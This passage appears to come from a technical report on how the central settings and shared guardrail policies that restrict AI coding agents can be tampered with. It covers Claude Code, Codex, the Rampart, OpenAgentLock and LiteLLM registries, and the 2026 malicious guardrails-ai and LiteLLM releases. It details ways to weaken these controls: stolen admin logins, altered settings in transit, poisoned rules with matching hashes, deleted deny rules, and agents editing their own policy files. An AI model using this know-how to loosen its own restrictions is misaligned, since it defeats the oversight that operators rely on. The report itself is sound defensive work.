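An Owner's account is probably the easiest place to attack, because one stolen login gives access to the whole organisation's settings. Anthropic advises companies to restrict the Owner role to trusted people. Its instructions go straight from editing to saving and deploying, with no second approver or waiting period. A company can require its Owners to have each edit reviewed, but a thief with an Owner's login would ignore that rule.

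The company also has to trust Anthropic's server. An intruder there, or a fault in Anthropic's software, could send altered settings to many customers at once. Customers already trust Anthropic to supply the Claude Code program, but they have more control over program updates. Anthropic says an organisation can choose a release channel that runs about a week behind and block versions newer than one it picks from starting. Its documentation describes no comparable delay for settings.

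Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code can also receive altered settings if someone intercepts its connection to the server or if certificate checks are turned off on the machine. Many companies inspect their employees' encrypted traffic through a proxy, and whoever controls that proxy could alter the settings.

Anthropic's documentation for server-managed settings describes no signature that would let Claude Code verify who approved the settings, and no way to pin a version or hash. A signature made with a key that the customer keeps outside the console would expose changes made on the server or in transit. It would also stop an attacker who had stolen only the Owner's login.

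A company may be able to test a change on a small group before sending it to everyone, but Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on this. On 24 November 2026, its page on server-managed settings still listed separate configurations for groups as unsupported. According to its general page on managed settings five days later, Enterprise customers could give each group its own configuration. If the newer page is right, an Owner can stage a rollout manually, but someone using a stolen account could still send a change to everyone at once.

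A company has more control with MDM because it can review each settings file in its own repository and send it to a few machines first. It can also install a helper program that computes the settings at startup. Claude Code won't start if this helper fails, so a company could write one that checks a policy's hash or signature and fails on a mismatch. But Claude Code doesn't run the helper if the server delivers any policy setting, so companies that rely on MDM still need to protect their Owners' accounts.

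Anthropic's audit log records the type of change, the account and device that made it, and references to the old and new values. Companies can get these records through an export or an API after contacting Anthropic. An alert on every change would help a security team spot a mistake or an edit from an unfamiliar device within minutes. It might miss settings altered in transit, since nobody would have edited them in the console. Claude Code's hooks wouldn't catch these alterations either, because the hook that reports configuration changes doesn't run when settings arrive from the server.

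All these protections depend on the user's cooperation. Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says that users can bypass them on unmanaged devices without administrator rights.

### Managed requirements in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also fetch rules that an administrator has set centrally. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a saved copy of these rules that is signed and has an expiry date. The signature protects the copy on the developer's machine, but OpenAI doesn't mention a signature from the administrator who wrote the rules.

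Codex continues without the central rules if its saved copy of them is missing or has expired and it can't fetch a new one. OpenAI doesn't describe an option to make it stop instead. In a long outage, Codex could therefore lose central restrictions that Claude Code would keep by using its saved copy.

A central edit can loosen less in Codex than in Claude Code. Codex's centrally managed command rules can forbid a command or require approval, but they can't allow one, and the strictest matching rule applies. An attacker who controlled the central file could still delete a prohibition or permit less restrictive sandbox modes. Codex also combines the server's requirements with the machine's field by field, so a restriction set only on the machine stays in force when an administrator adds an unrelated setting on the server. Claude Code's default could discard that restriction.

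## Community rule registries and templates fetched from GitHub

The rules in a community registry often come from strangers, unlike the rules that Claude Code and Codex download, which the customer's own administrators write. Three projects show how this sharing works. Rampart compares each command, file operation and web request that an agent attempts with written policies, and blocks what they forbid. OpenAgentLock does the same for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, can run guardrails on the messages passing through it, for example to mask personal data.

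| | Rampart | OpenAgentLock | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users get rules | Install a policy by name, or sync a whole git repository | Install a rule by its id | Choose a template in the admin console |
| Who can propose changes | Anyone, for the registry; for a synced repository, whoever its owner lets in | Anyone | Anyone |
| Documented review | Contributors supply tests and a description | Automated check of the file's format | At least one test, automated checks, a signed legal agreement |
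| Check on download | SHA-256 hash | None described | None described |
| Pinning a version | No option described | Not yet possible | No, but users can choose the copy bundled with their release |
| Do later changes reach rules in use? | Synced: yes, within about five minutes if polling is on. Installed by name: apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

### Who can change a shared rule

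Anyone can propose a change to the three public collections through a pull request, a set of edits that a maintainer has to accept before it takes effect. OpenAgentLock's catalogue is a set of YAML files in a public GitHub repository. According to its README, an automated check compares each proposed rule with the required format. The README doesn't mention review by a second person. A format check would reject a misspelled field but accept a deny rule that someone had narrowed until it matched almost nothing.

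More users now depend on that review than when the project began. In *docs(policies): pivot to the rules registry as the primary install flow*, the developer knhn1004 (2026) rewrote OpenAgentLock's guide around the catalogue because typical users no longer write their own rules.

LiteLLM keeps its templates in one file in its main repository. According to LiteLLM's *Contributing Code*, contributors must include at least one test, pass the automated checks and sign a legal agreement. For example, in February 2026, *refactor(policies): prefix SG guardrail policy IDs with country code* (ron-zhong, 2026) renamed 14 guardrails in two templates for Singapore. An automated reviewer judged the change safe, and LiteLLM's chief executive merged it the same day.

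That was reasonable for a renaming. But the two templates kept their ids, and LiteLLM's template format has no version field. Administrators who chose a Singapore template before that day got different guardrail names from those who chose the same template afterward, with no label showing the change. A weakened guardrail would have reached them in the same way.

ShieldNet 360, a tool that blocks or inspects traffic to AI services and other websites, has a stricter procedure for loosening a rule than for adding one. Its *Rule Contribution Guide* asks anyone who removes or relaxes a rule for a reason, any evidence of false alarms and, where possible, a test. It also asks for a changelog entry, so that operators know which version stopped catching a pattern. Other registries could easily adopt this procedure, which covers the change users are least likely to notice.

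### What a checksum proves

Rampart computes the SHA-256 hash of each community policy it downloads and compares it with an expected value. Its documentation doesn't specify where that value is stored. If the value is in the same repository as the policy, the check offers little protection against someone who has taken over the repository.

Suppose the registry lists a policy with the hash 7e1a...c4. An attacker who can edit the repository deletes a deny rule from the policy, which changes its hash to b0b0...ff, and then puts the new hash in the registry. Rampart would download the policy and the registry, find that the hashes match and install the policy. The match proves only that the file arrived as the repository supplied it, not who wrote it or whether anyone approved it.

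In ShieldNet 360's procedure, a contributor who edits a rule file also computes its new hash and enters it in a manifest in the same repository. An automated check then confirms that the hash matches the file. A dishonest contributor could follow the same steps and pass the check. ShieldNet 360 describes the manifest as signed, which would help if people who can only edit the repository had no access to the signing key.

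Rampart's developers acknowledge in their *Threat model*, last reviewed in March 2026, that the registry sits in the project's main repository and that an attacker who compromised that repository could introduce malicious policies. Rampart's contribution instructions name a separate repository for policies, so it isn't clear which one users depend on. The developers suggest previewing a policy before installing it and running a checker that flags suspicious patterns. In *OWASP coverage*, which compares Rampart with a published list of risks to AI agents, they give their supply chain protection a yellow mark instead of the full tick.

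A hash protects against a compromised registry only if the user gets the expected value from a source other than that registry. A team could pin a policy it has reviewed by keeping the hash in its own repository. It would have to write the check itself, because Rampart's documented install command accepts a policy's name but no version or hash.

When someone installs a rule, OpenAgentLock adds it to the machine's live policy and computes a new hash of the result. Sessions already running keep the old policy until they reload, so an installation can't change the rules in the middle of a task. But OpenAgentLock computes this hash after downloading the rule, so the hash can't reveal earlier tampering.

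### When later changes reach installed rules

Rampart offers two ways to get shared policies, and they carry different risks. The fetch command downloads one policy into a folder on the user's machine. As far as Rampart's documentation shows, the file then stays the same until someone runs the command again. The sync command copies a git repository and loads every YAML file in its top folder. With the "watch" option, Rampart checks the repository every five minutes by default. It also reloads changed files without a restart, so an edit to the repository can reach a running agent within minutes.

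Rampart's five-minute polling spreads mistakes faster than Claude Code's hourly polling. An error that someone corrects after 15 minutes would reach every online machine that polls a Rampart repository, though the correction would follow within five minutes. Sync is meant for teams that own the repository, but the command accepts any repository with an https address. A team that depends on someone else's policies could get most of the effect of a pin by syncing from its own copy of the repository and merging upstream changes only after reading them.

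In Rampart's default set-up, the agent can also edit the policy files locally because it runs under the user account that owns them. The developers recommend a separate account for production.

When a rule is installed, OpenAgentLock copies it into the local policy. According to OpenAgentLock's *Policies and rules*, removing a registry doesn't affect the rules already installed from it, which suggests they no longer depend on it. The guide doesn't explain whether the command that refreshes the catalogue can change installed rules, so a team should test this before relying on it.

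New installations are less predictable because registry rules can change under the same id, as OpenAgentLock's *Per-Repo Policy* warns. Two colleagues who install the same rule a month apart may get different protection. The developers have put off version pinning until the registry can publish revisions that never change. Until pinning is available, they advise users to watch the registry for changes and write critical rules directly into their own policy. A project can also store a rule's full text alongside its code, where later edits will show up in code review.

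OpenAgentLock lets a company add a private registry alongside the public one. If both contain a rule with the same id, the software stops and prompts the user to choose between them, so a stranger can't replace a company's internal rule by publishing another with the same id. Users should still check that an installed rule blocks anything, because OpenAgentLock's built-in policy starts in a monitoring mode that records forbidden actions but lets them through.

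### LiteLLM templates as one-time copies

LiteLLM fetches its list of templates from GitHub every time an administrator asks for it, but a policy created from a template appears to be a one-time copy. LiteLLM's *Policy Templates* describes the process. The administrator selects a template and sees which of its guardrails already exist on the gateway. LiteLLM creates the missing ones that the administrator selects, then fills in a policy form from the template. The administrator can edit the form and saves it as a new policy, which has no effect until someone attaches it to particular teams, models or other requests. LiteLLM doesn't state that the saved policy is independent of GitHub, but no step in this process would update it.

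If so, a poisoned template would affect administrators who import it while it is on GitHub, but not earlier imports. Corrections wouldn't reach earlier imports either. Importing the template again may not help, because LiteLLM skips guardrails that already exist. If an upstream author fixed a faulty pattern but kept the guardrail's name, an administrator who imported the template again would probably keep the faulty version. The Singapore change renamed guardrails, so a repeated import would probably create 14 new guardrails next to the old ones.

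When GitHub is unreachable, LiteLLM shows the templates bundled with the installed release, so two administrators may see different content on the same day if one of them has a network fault. An operator can also set LiteLLM to always use the bundled copy. This roughly pins the version, because the templates then change only when the operator upgrades LiteLLM, but it also makes the operator rely on the LiteLLM package, which attackers have compromised in the past.

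An administrator should read a template in full before importing it. In its guidelines, LiteLLM tells contributors to test any custom code thoroughly, which implies that a template can contain code as well as settings.

Other vendors treat shared rules as starting points too. HOL publishes twenty reviewed "recipes" for its Guard product, each with test cases and known limitations, and applies none of them automatically. Check Point gives customers who host its AI Guardrails themselves a starter file of recommended policies. According to Check Point's *Configuring policies in Self-hosted AI Guardrails*, customers keep the file in their own storage, and the software picks up any edit within a few minutes. No outside author can change the file once it is there, but the software keeps no edit history, so customers have to keep their own.

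### A research policy that loses a rule

Rampart's community policy "research-agent" is for agents that search the web and summarise documents. In outline, it contains these rules:

```
default: deny
allow  read          .md, .txt, .pdf and .html files
allow  run           cat, head, tail, grep, ls, find
allow  fetch/search  wikipedia.org, github.com, arxiv.org and two others
deny   write/edit    everything
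deny   read          SSH keys, AWS credentials, .env files
```

An agent under this policy can read a PDF and look up an article on Wikipedia, but it can't edit a file. If several Rampart policies apply to an action, any deny rule overrides every allow rule. If no rule matches, the default applies.

Suppose a laboratory syncs this policy from a shared repository, and the laboratory's own policy contains one deny rule, against deleting folders. An upstream maintainer then removes the shared rule against writing because it looks redundant, since the file already denies everything it doesn't allow. Whether the laboratory's machines still block writing depends on their default. Rampart's standard profile allows anything that no rule mentions, while its "paranoid" profile denies it.

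| Upstream edit | If the default in force is allow | If the default in force is deny |
|---|---|---|
| Allows deleting folders | Still blocked by the laboratory's own rule | Still blocked by the laboratory's own rule |
| Removes the rule against writing | The agent can now edit files | Still blocked by the default |
| Adds a website to the allowed list | No change, because the agent could already visit it | The agent can now visit it |

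Rampart's documentation promises that synced policies "can't weaken your global policy". This is true of the deny rules that the laboratory wrote itself, as the first row shows. In the second row, the rule against writing existed only upstream. After its removal, no deny rule remains to win:

```
actions blocked by a deny rule = local deny rules ∪ shared deny rules
```

Removing a rule from the shared set removes it from the combined set unless the local set contains the same rule. The third row shows a different gap in the promise. A laboratory that denies everything by default has no explicit rule against the new website, so under Rampart's published order of evaluation, the shared allow rule takes effect. The stricter default therefore protects the laboratory against deleted deny rules but not against new allow rules.

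The laboratory can close the first gap by copying the rules against editing files and reading credentials into its own policy. It can close the second by writing its own deny rules for destinations that would do serious harm. Rampart also has a command that shows how it would treat a given action. After every sync, a short script could use this command to confirm that the agent still can't edit a file or open a credentials file. This test would catch a deleted rule or a changed default, whether the change was careless or malicious.

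Reading the policy before installing it would show that its credentials rule covers only the agent's file-reading tool. The policy also allows shell commands that display files, so a team should add a rule that protects the same paths there. OpenAgentLock gives rule authors sound advice for this, which is to match the sensitive path wherever it appears in a command instead of listing the programs that might read it. Rampart also has a built-in profile called research-agent whose default is allow, so a user who mistakes it for this policy gets a much less restricted agent.

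### Policies that can remove what they inherit

LiteLLM lets one policy inherit guardrails from another and then add or remove some:

```
guardrails in the policy = (inherited ∪ added) − removed
```

In an example from LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies*, a policy called "base" masks personal data and filters toxic language. A second policy, "relaxed", inherits from "base" but removes the toxicity filter. A tighten-only merge like APM's would reject that removal.

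LiteLLM, unlike APM, lets an administrator remove a guardrail for one team, which is useful when, for example, that team tests software with invented customer records that don't need masking. But a strong baseline then doesn't guarantee that every team is protected, because anyone who can edit a team's policy can switch off a guardrail that the security team considered compulsory.

An imported template can also name a parent policy and list guardrails to remove, although LiteLLM notes that the removal list is usually empty. Administrators who import a template should check both fields, because its title and description could mention extra protection even if the removal list takes some away.

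LiteLLM's documentation also makes it hard to predict the effect of removing a guardrail. In one example, a baseline policy applies masking to all requests, and a testing team's policy inherits from the baseline and removes the masking. LiteLLM says the team then runs without masking. But the same page describes policies as additive when several match a request, and the baseline also matches the testing team's requests, which would seem to restore the masking. Administrators should check LiteLLM's test page, which lists the guardrails in effect for a given team, instead of working them out from the rules.

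OpenAgentLock takes the opposite approach to policy files that come with a code repository. It immediately applies any new restriction in the file and ignores anything that would allow an action, disable a rule or replace one. The developers plan to let an operator approve exceptions, but they haven't built this yet. Each approval would be tied to the file's exact hash, so any later edit would need approval again. This would allow exceptions like LiteLLM's without letting anyone expand them unnoticed.

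### No reported poisoning of a guardrail registry

The documentation of Rampart, OpenAgentLock and LiteLLM reports no case of anyone poisoning a shared policy, rule or template. Rampart's threat model describes an attack on its registry only as a possibility.

This is weak evidence that the registries are safe. The projects are young (OpenAgentLock hasn't reached version 1.0), so they may not have attracted attackers yet. Poisoning would also be easy to miss, because a missing deny rule produces no error message and the agent succeeds at an action the rule would have blocked. Researchers have already found malicious entries in public catalogues of agent skills, which people also install by name from strangers.

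Rampart and OpenAgentLock log their decisions about an agent's actions. A team that keeps these logs can search them for actions that its rules used to block and now allow, then check whether anyone on the team changed the rules.

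## The malicious guardrails-ai release of May 2026

Attackers have tampered with the software that applies guardrails, though nobody has reported a poisoned policy in a guardrail registry. On 11 May 2026, they published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. LiteLLM, the gateway whose policy templates administrators import from GitHub, suffered similar attacks in March and October.

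### Checks that arrive as code

Developers use guardrails-ai to add safety checks to an application and to make a model's output follow a set structure. Each check is called a validator. One might reject a reply that contains a phone number, and another a reply that isn't valid JSON. Developers can install validators by name from the Guardrails Hub, the project's registry.

A validator is a small program, so it can do things that a rule like `deny: export_customer_records` can't, such as asking a second model to judge a reply. But whoever installs a validator runs its author's code inside the application.

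The Hub's installer added another risk. To install a validator, it fetches a manifest, a file that describes the package. In versions up to 0.6.7, it also ran a script named in the manifest without checking the script, according to *Guardrails AI contains a code injection vulnerability* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Anyone who could publish a malicious package on the Hub could run code on every machine that installed it, before the validator had checked any messages. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists an older flaw, from 2024, in which the library could run Python code hidden in an XML file. No report connects either flaw to the May attack.

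A machine that runs these checks is a good target for theft because the library reads messages that often contain users' data, and it runs inside an application that usually holds a key for a model provider. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* also lists cloud credentials and development secrets as targets, because companies use the library in their cloud systems and CI jobs.

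### From a stolen token to a quarantined package

According to Gurucul's summary of the maintainers' account, the attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token, which lets a program act as that employee. The attacker used it to start automated workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. These workflows exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish version 0.10.1 on PyPI. Gurucul doesn't explain how the attacker got the token.

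Attackers had used the method before. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) described attackers who had altered GitHub workflows in many projects to send PyPI tokens to outside servers. They don't seem to have used the tokens on PyPI.

According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), the release was published at about 6 PM Pacific time on 11 May. That was about 9 AM on 12 May in Singapore, so a team there that searched its logs only for 11 May would miss an infection.

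In *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), the security company SafeDep compared the release with version 0.10.0 and found 15 extra lines at the end of one file. Whenever a program on a Linux machine loaded the library, these lines downloaded a second program from the attackers' server and ran it. They did nothing on macOS or Windows. An automated scan that installed the package without loading it would have detected no suspicious activity.

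SafeDep couldn't recover the second program. In OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), Google's open-source security team describes malware that steals credentials, spreads to other packages it can reach and tries to stay on the machine. Google attributes it to a group called TeamPCP, whose campaign also hit the TanStack web-programming packages. Gurucul points out that the attackers could replace the second program at any time without publishing a new release. A hash of the package would cover the 15 added lines but not the program they fetched.

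Security researchers identified the release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the whole project, including the clean versions. A company that had pinned 0.10.0 was safe from the malware but would have been unable to install that version from PyPI on a new server. The maintainers told users to install 0.10.0 from GitHub in the meantime. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, the US government's record of the incident, lists 0.10.2 as a second safe version.

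The maintainers told anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential it could reach. They also announced that all API keys for the Guardrails Hub and for Snowglobe, another of their services, would stop working at 2 PM Pacific time on 13 May, which would make any Hub keys the malware had copied useless.

The maintainers found no requests to their own infrastructure from version 0.10.1, and no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems. These findings are only weak evidence about whether users' machines were infected, because the malicious code contacted the attackers' server and could have infected a machine without sending anything to Guardrails AI.

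Public databases disagree on some details. A second GitLab entry dates the malware to 19 May and attributes it to a stolen account on npm, the JavaScript package registry. That entry probably describes a different attack in the same campaign, since guardrails-ai is a Python package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) marks every version up to 0.10.1 as affected, although its text lists 0.10.0 as safe. A scanner that relied on the version list would flag the release the maintainers recommended.

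### Stealing credentials and weakening rules

The reported malware stole credentials, and no report shows that it weakened anyone's guardrails. SafeDep found no other changed files in the package, so the library's checks were unchanged from version 0.10.0. The second program could have altered policies on an infected machine, but neither Google nor Gurucul describes it doing so.

Judging by their access, the attackers could probably have weakened the checks. Someone who can publish a release can change any line in it, including the lines that decide what happens after a validator finds a problem. A release that counted failed checks as passed would have disabled the guardrails of every application that installed it. If the stolen secrets included credentials for publishing validators, the attackers could have altered the validators too, though nobody has reported that they had such credentials.

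A weakened library would also have been harder to notice, and discovery might have taken weeks instead of two hours. The actual release downloaded a program from an unfamiliar address, which malware scanners look for. A changed check needs no outside connection and, like a missing deny rule, produces no error message.

Attackers still have good reasons to prefer stealing credentials. A stolen cloud key is useful whoever the victim is, but a disabled check helps only an attacker who knows which application relies on it and can send that application requests. Poisoning a guardrail library to disable its checks therefore makes more sense for someone with a particular target than for a group that attacks 170 packages in one night.

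If an infected machine held a GitHub token with write access to a company's central policy file, the thief could also use it later to weaken the company's rules. In another part of the May campaign, SafeDep found that the malware in the npm packages used stolen GitHub tokens to add Claude Code settings files to victims' repositories, so that the malware ran when a developer opened the project. The attackers used the settings to spread their code, and SafeDep doesn't report that they relaxed any permissions. A team that installed 0.10.1 should still replace its credentials and check its guardrail configurations for changes made since that day.

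### The LiteLLM compromises

Two months earlier, an attack on LiteLLM had begun in a security tool. LiteLLM's developers scanned their code with Trivy, which looks for known vulnerabilities, without pinning its version. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that a compromised copy of Trivy probably ran during a scan. All build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them.

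On 24 March 2026 the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both contained code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers running its official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs) were safe because the image pins its dependencies. People who installed LiteLLM without naming a version were at risk, as were people who used an agent framework or MCP server that installed it for them.

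LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts LiteLLM's usual rate for all versions at about 1,700. Using the longer window, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

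LiteLLM then moved its releases to a new build system with isolated steps and signed Docker images. On 21 October 2026, attackers used that system to publish a malicious version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that a LiteLLM developer had put in a public repository in May. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. In October the attackers used the key to enter an internal tool for running agents, which held a GitHub token with control over all of the company's repositories.

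A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the company's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

This time, Docker users were exposed too. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images until the company removed them. Anyone who fetched an image by either label during that time received the malware, but users who had pinned an older image by its hash did not. The build system had also signed the release, so checking for a valid signature did not protect users.

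PyPI stopped offering version 1.107.0 after less than two hours. By then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

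### Who a pin, a lockfile or a delay would have protected

All four malicious Python releases were new versions that disappeared from PyPI within hours. An exact pin, a lockfile and a delay of a few days would each have protected most users, but they fail in different circumstances:

| Situation | Exact version pin | Lockfile with hashes | Three-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server reinstalls its packages while the bad release is available | Protected | Protected | Protected |
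| Another package installs the affected one | Exposed, unless the pins cover indirect dependencies | Protected | Protected |
| A developer deliberately upgrades while the bad release is available | Exposed | Exposed | Protected |
| A release with a weakened check goes unnoticed for a month | Protected until the next upgrade | Protected until the next upgrade | Exposed after three days |

Pinning a version number had another weakness. PyPI used to let projects add new files to old releases, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that users had pinned years before. In a July 2026 notice quoted by Willison (2026), PyPI announced that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and said it knew of no attack that had used this gap. A lockfile with hashes already protected users from this, because it wouldn't contain the new file's hash.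 PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output doesn't give this protection.

Neither kind of pin helps during an upgrade. A developer who refreshed a lockfile an hour after the guardrails-ai release would have recorded the malicious version's hash as the correct one, and every later installation would have tried to fetch that version. Waiting before installing new releases helps protect against this. PyPI suggests three days as an example, and the installers pip and uv can both enforce the delay. Three days would have been more than enough for all four releases, because researchers and automated scanners examine new packages without waiting for ordinary users to install them.

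Delaying an upgrade is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out an exploit from a published fix before users have upgraded. PyPI therefore recommends combining a delay with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. For a guardrail library, a sensible arrangement is a lockfile for every installation, a delay of several days for routine upgrades, and a reviewed exception for urgent ones.

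A delay helps only if somebody discovers the problem before the delay ends. Somebody will probably notice malware that contacts an unfamiliar server in that time, but is much less likely to notice a validator that has silently stopped rejecting anything. Before deploying each new version, teams can check for this failure themselves by testing the version on a saved set of messages that their guardrails must block.

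## Moved version tags in GitHub Actions and the limits of pinning

Pinning a guardrail library to version 0.10.0 protects a team only if "0.10.0" keeps referring to the same files. This mostly holds on PyPI, but on GitHub, where many teams keep their shared policies, anyone with enough access to a repository can move an existing version tag to new content. Attackers did this to two widely used tools, in March 2025 and March 2026.

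### Why a tag can move and a hash can't

GitHub stores projects in Git, which saves each state of a project as a commit. Git computes a commit's hash from its files, author, date, message and the commit before it, so changing any of these produces a different hash. A tag such as v1.2.0 is a name that points to a commit. A maintainer can point it at another commit, and a program that fetches v1.2.0 then gets the new files without a warning. Git's documentation recommends publishing a new tag instead, but Git doesn't enforce this.

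*Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tags change by comparing each public repository's tags between an archive's repeated visits. It found 10.2 million altered tags in about 189,000 repositories, or 0.4% of those it could compare. Most of these tags had disappeared. In 626,000 cases the tag pointed somewhere new, and 68% of those moves changed the project's files. The true number of altered tags is probably higher, because the archive misses a tag that moves and moves back between visits.

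A moved tag is more dangerous for a policy than a deleted one because the download still succeeds but returns different rules. If a tag is deleted, the download fails, and somebody may notice.

### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running CI jobs. A job can include "actions", ready-made steps that GitHub downloads from other people's repositories each time the job runs. Most projects refer to these actions by tag. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows, the files that define jobs, and found that only 6.3% pinned any action to a hash.

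The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change touches. On 14 March 2025, an attacker pointed all 361 of its version tags at one malicious commit (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). The commit's title described routine lockfile maintenance, but its code copied passwords and access tokens from the build machine's memory into the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Even projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version ran this code at their next job.

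The monitoring company StepSecurity noticed unusual behaviour that day. GitHub removed the action about 21 hours after the attack began, and a clean copy returned eight hours later, according to the timeline in BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack compromises popular GitHub Action used by over 23000 organizations*. During those eight hours, even a job pinned to a safe commit would probably have failed, because there was no repository to download the action from.

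According to OSV, more than 23,000 repositories used the action, but far fewer leaked secrets. The security company Endor Labs, quoted in Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*, counted 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets into their logs. Endor Labs explains that some of the 614 had pinned a hash, and others ran their jobs before the attacker had moved every tag.

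GitGuardian found that 30% of recent workflow changes mentioning the action pinned it to a commit, so hash pins protected only a minority of users. A pin could also keep the malicious code in use after the maintainers restored the tags. People who used tags had nothing to update, but anyone who had pinned the malicious commit's hash had to replace it.

Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, traced the tj-actions attack back to November 2024, when attackers exploited a workflow of the code checker SpotBugs and from there gained access to another project, reviewdog. The US cybersecurity agency CISA considers it possible that a compromised reviewdog action then led to the compromise of tj-actions (*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files*, 2025).

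### The Trivy compromise of March 2026

A year later attackers moved the tags of GitHub Actions for Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise probably exposed LiteLLM's publishing passwords. According to the maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attackers used stolen credentials to move 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action on 19 March, along with all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. The malicious versions were available for about 12 hours for trivy-action and about four hours for setup-trivy. SecuriTricks' *Widespread GitHub Actions Tag Compromise Exposes CI/CD Secrets* (2026) estimates that more than 10,000 workflow files could have been exposed to the attack.

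Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that each malicious commit copied the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced. The malware ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected. But the forgeries left traces. Each had the date of an old release, yet the commit before it dated from March 2026, and each changed only one file where the original had changed several. GitHub had also signed many of the original commits, while the forgeries were unsigned, so a tool that required signatures could have rejected them.

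Tag 0.35.0 was the only one the attackers didn't move. The maintainers had recently turned on a GitHub setting that locks the tags of new releases, and in their advisory they credit it with protecting this one. Aqua Security also attributes this to the tag already pointing to the commit the attackers started from. The company warns against relying on the setting, because GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags too. The setting also made the repair harder, because GitHub wouldn't let the maintainers reuse the old tag names and they had to republish 0.34.0 as v0.34.0.

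Users who had pinned trivy-action to a safe commit made after 9 April 2025 were unharmed. Those who had pinned it to an older commit were only partly protected. The pinned code was clean, but it called setup-trivy by its tag, so for four hours it installed malware. These users had pinned the action as security guides recommend, but were still exposed by a tag reference inside trivy-action, which they didn't control.

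### Policies fetched by branch, tag or web address

An agent can fetch its guardrail configuration in the same ways. Suppose the retailer's support agent loads its refund policy from a shared source:

| How the agent refers to the policy | What it receives | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Branch name, such as `main` | The newest accepted version | Anyone who can get an edit accepted |
| Tag, such as `v1.2.0` | Whatever the tag points to now | Anyone who can move the tag |
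| Plain web address | Whatever the server sends | The server's operator, an intruder, or a later owner of the domain |
| Full commit hash | One fixed set of files | Nobody, though the download can fail |
| Web address plus expected hash | One fixed file | Nobody, because an altered file fails the check |

A tag is more misleading than a branch, because users expect a branch to change but assume a tag is stable. A plain web address is the hardest to investigate afterwards, because it has no built-in history and the server can send different rules to different agents.

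*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) reports GitHub's guidance that a full commit hash is the only way to use an action as a fixed release, and notes that organisations can require such hashes. An equivalent rule for policies would also have to cover parent policies. APM, for example, lets a project pin its policy's hash but documents no way to pin that policy's parent, which could leave the same gap as the old trivy-action commits. A lockfile with a hash for every policy in the chain closes the gap, and Microsoft's proposal for signed policy bundles would require one.

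### The npm study of pinning

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested the usual pinning advice on npm, the JavaScript package registry. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm, and reconstructed what npm would have installed for each on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then simulated the same installs with every direct dependency (a package the project itself names) pinned to an exact version that was never updated during the year.

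| Average per project | As written | Direct dependencies pinned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency links that accept new versions automatically | 432.4 | 427.8 | −1% |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 | −18% |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 | +27% |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 | +47% |

Pinning barely reduced the number of places where a malicious update could enter, because most dependencies are indirect. The median GitHub project listed 11 packages, which brought in another 150 whose version rules the project didn't write.

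The effect also depended on the project's size. In the statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of automatically updating links by

```
−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of packages installed)
```

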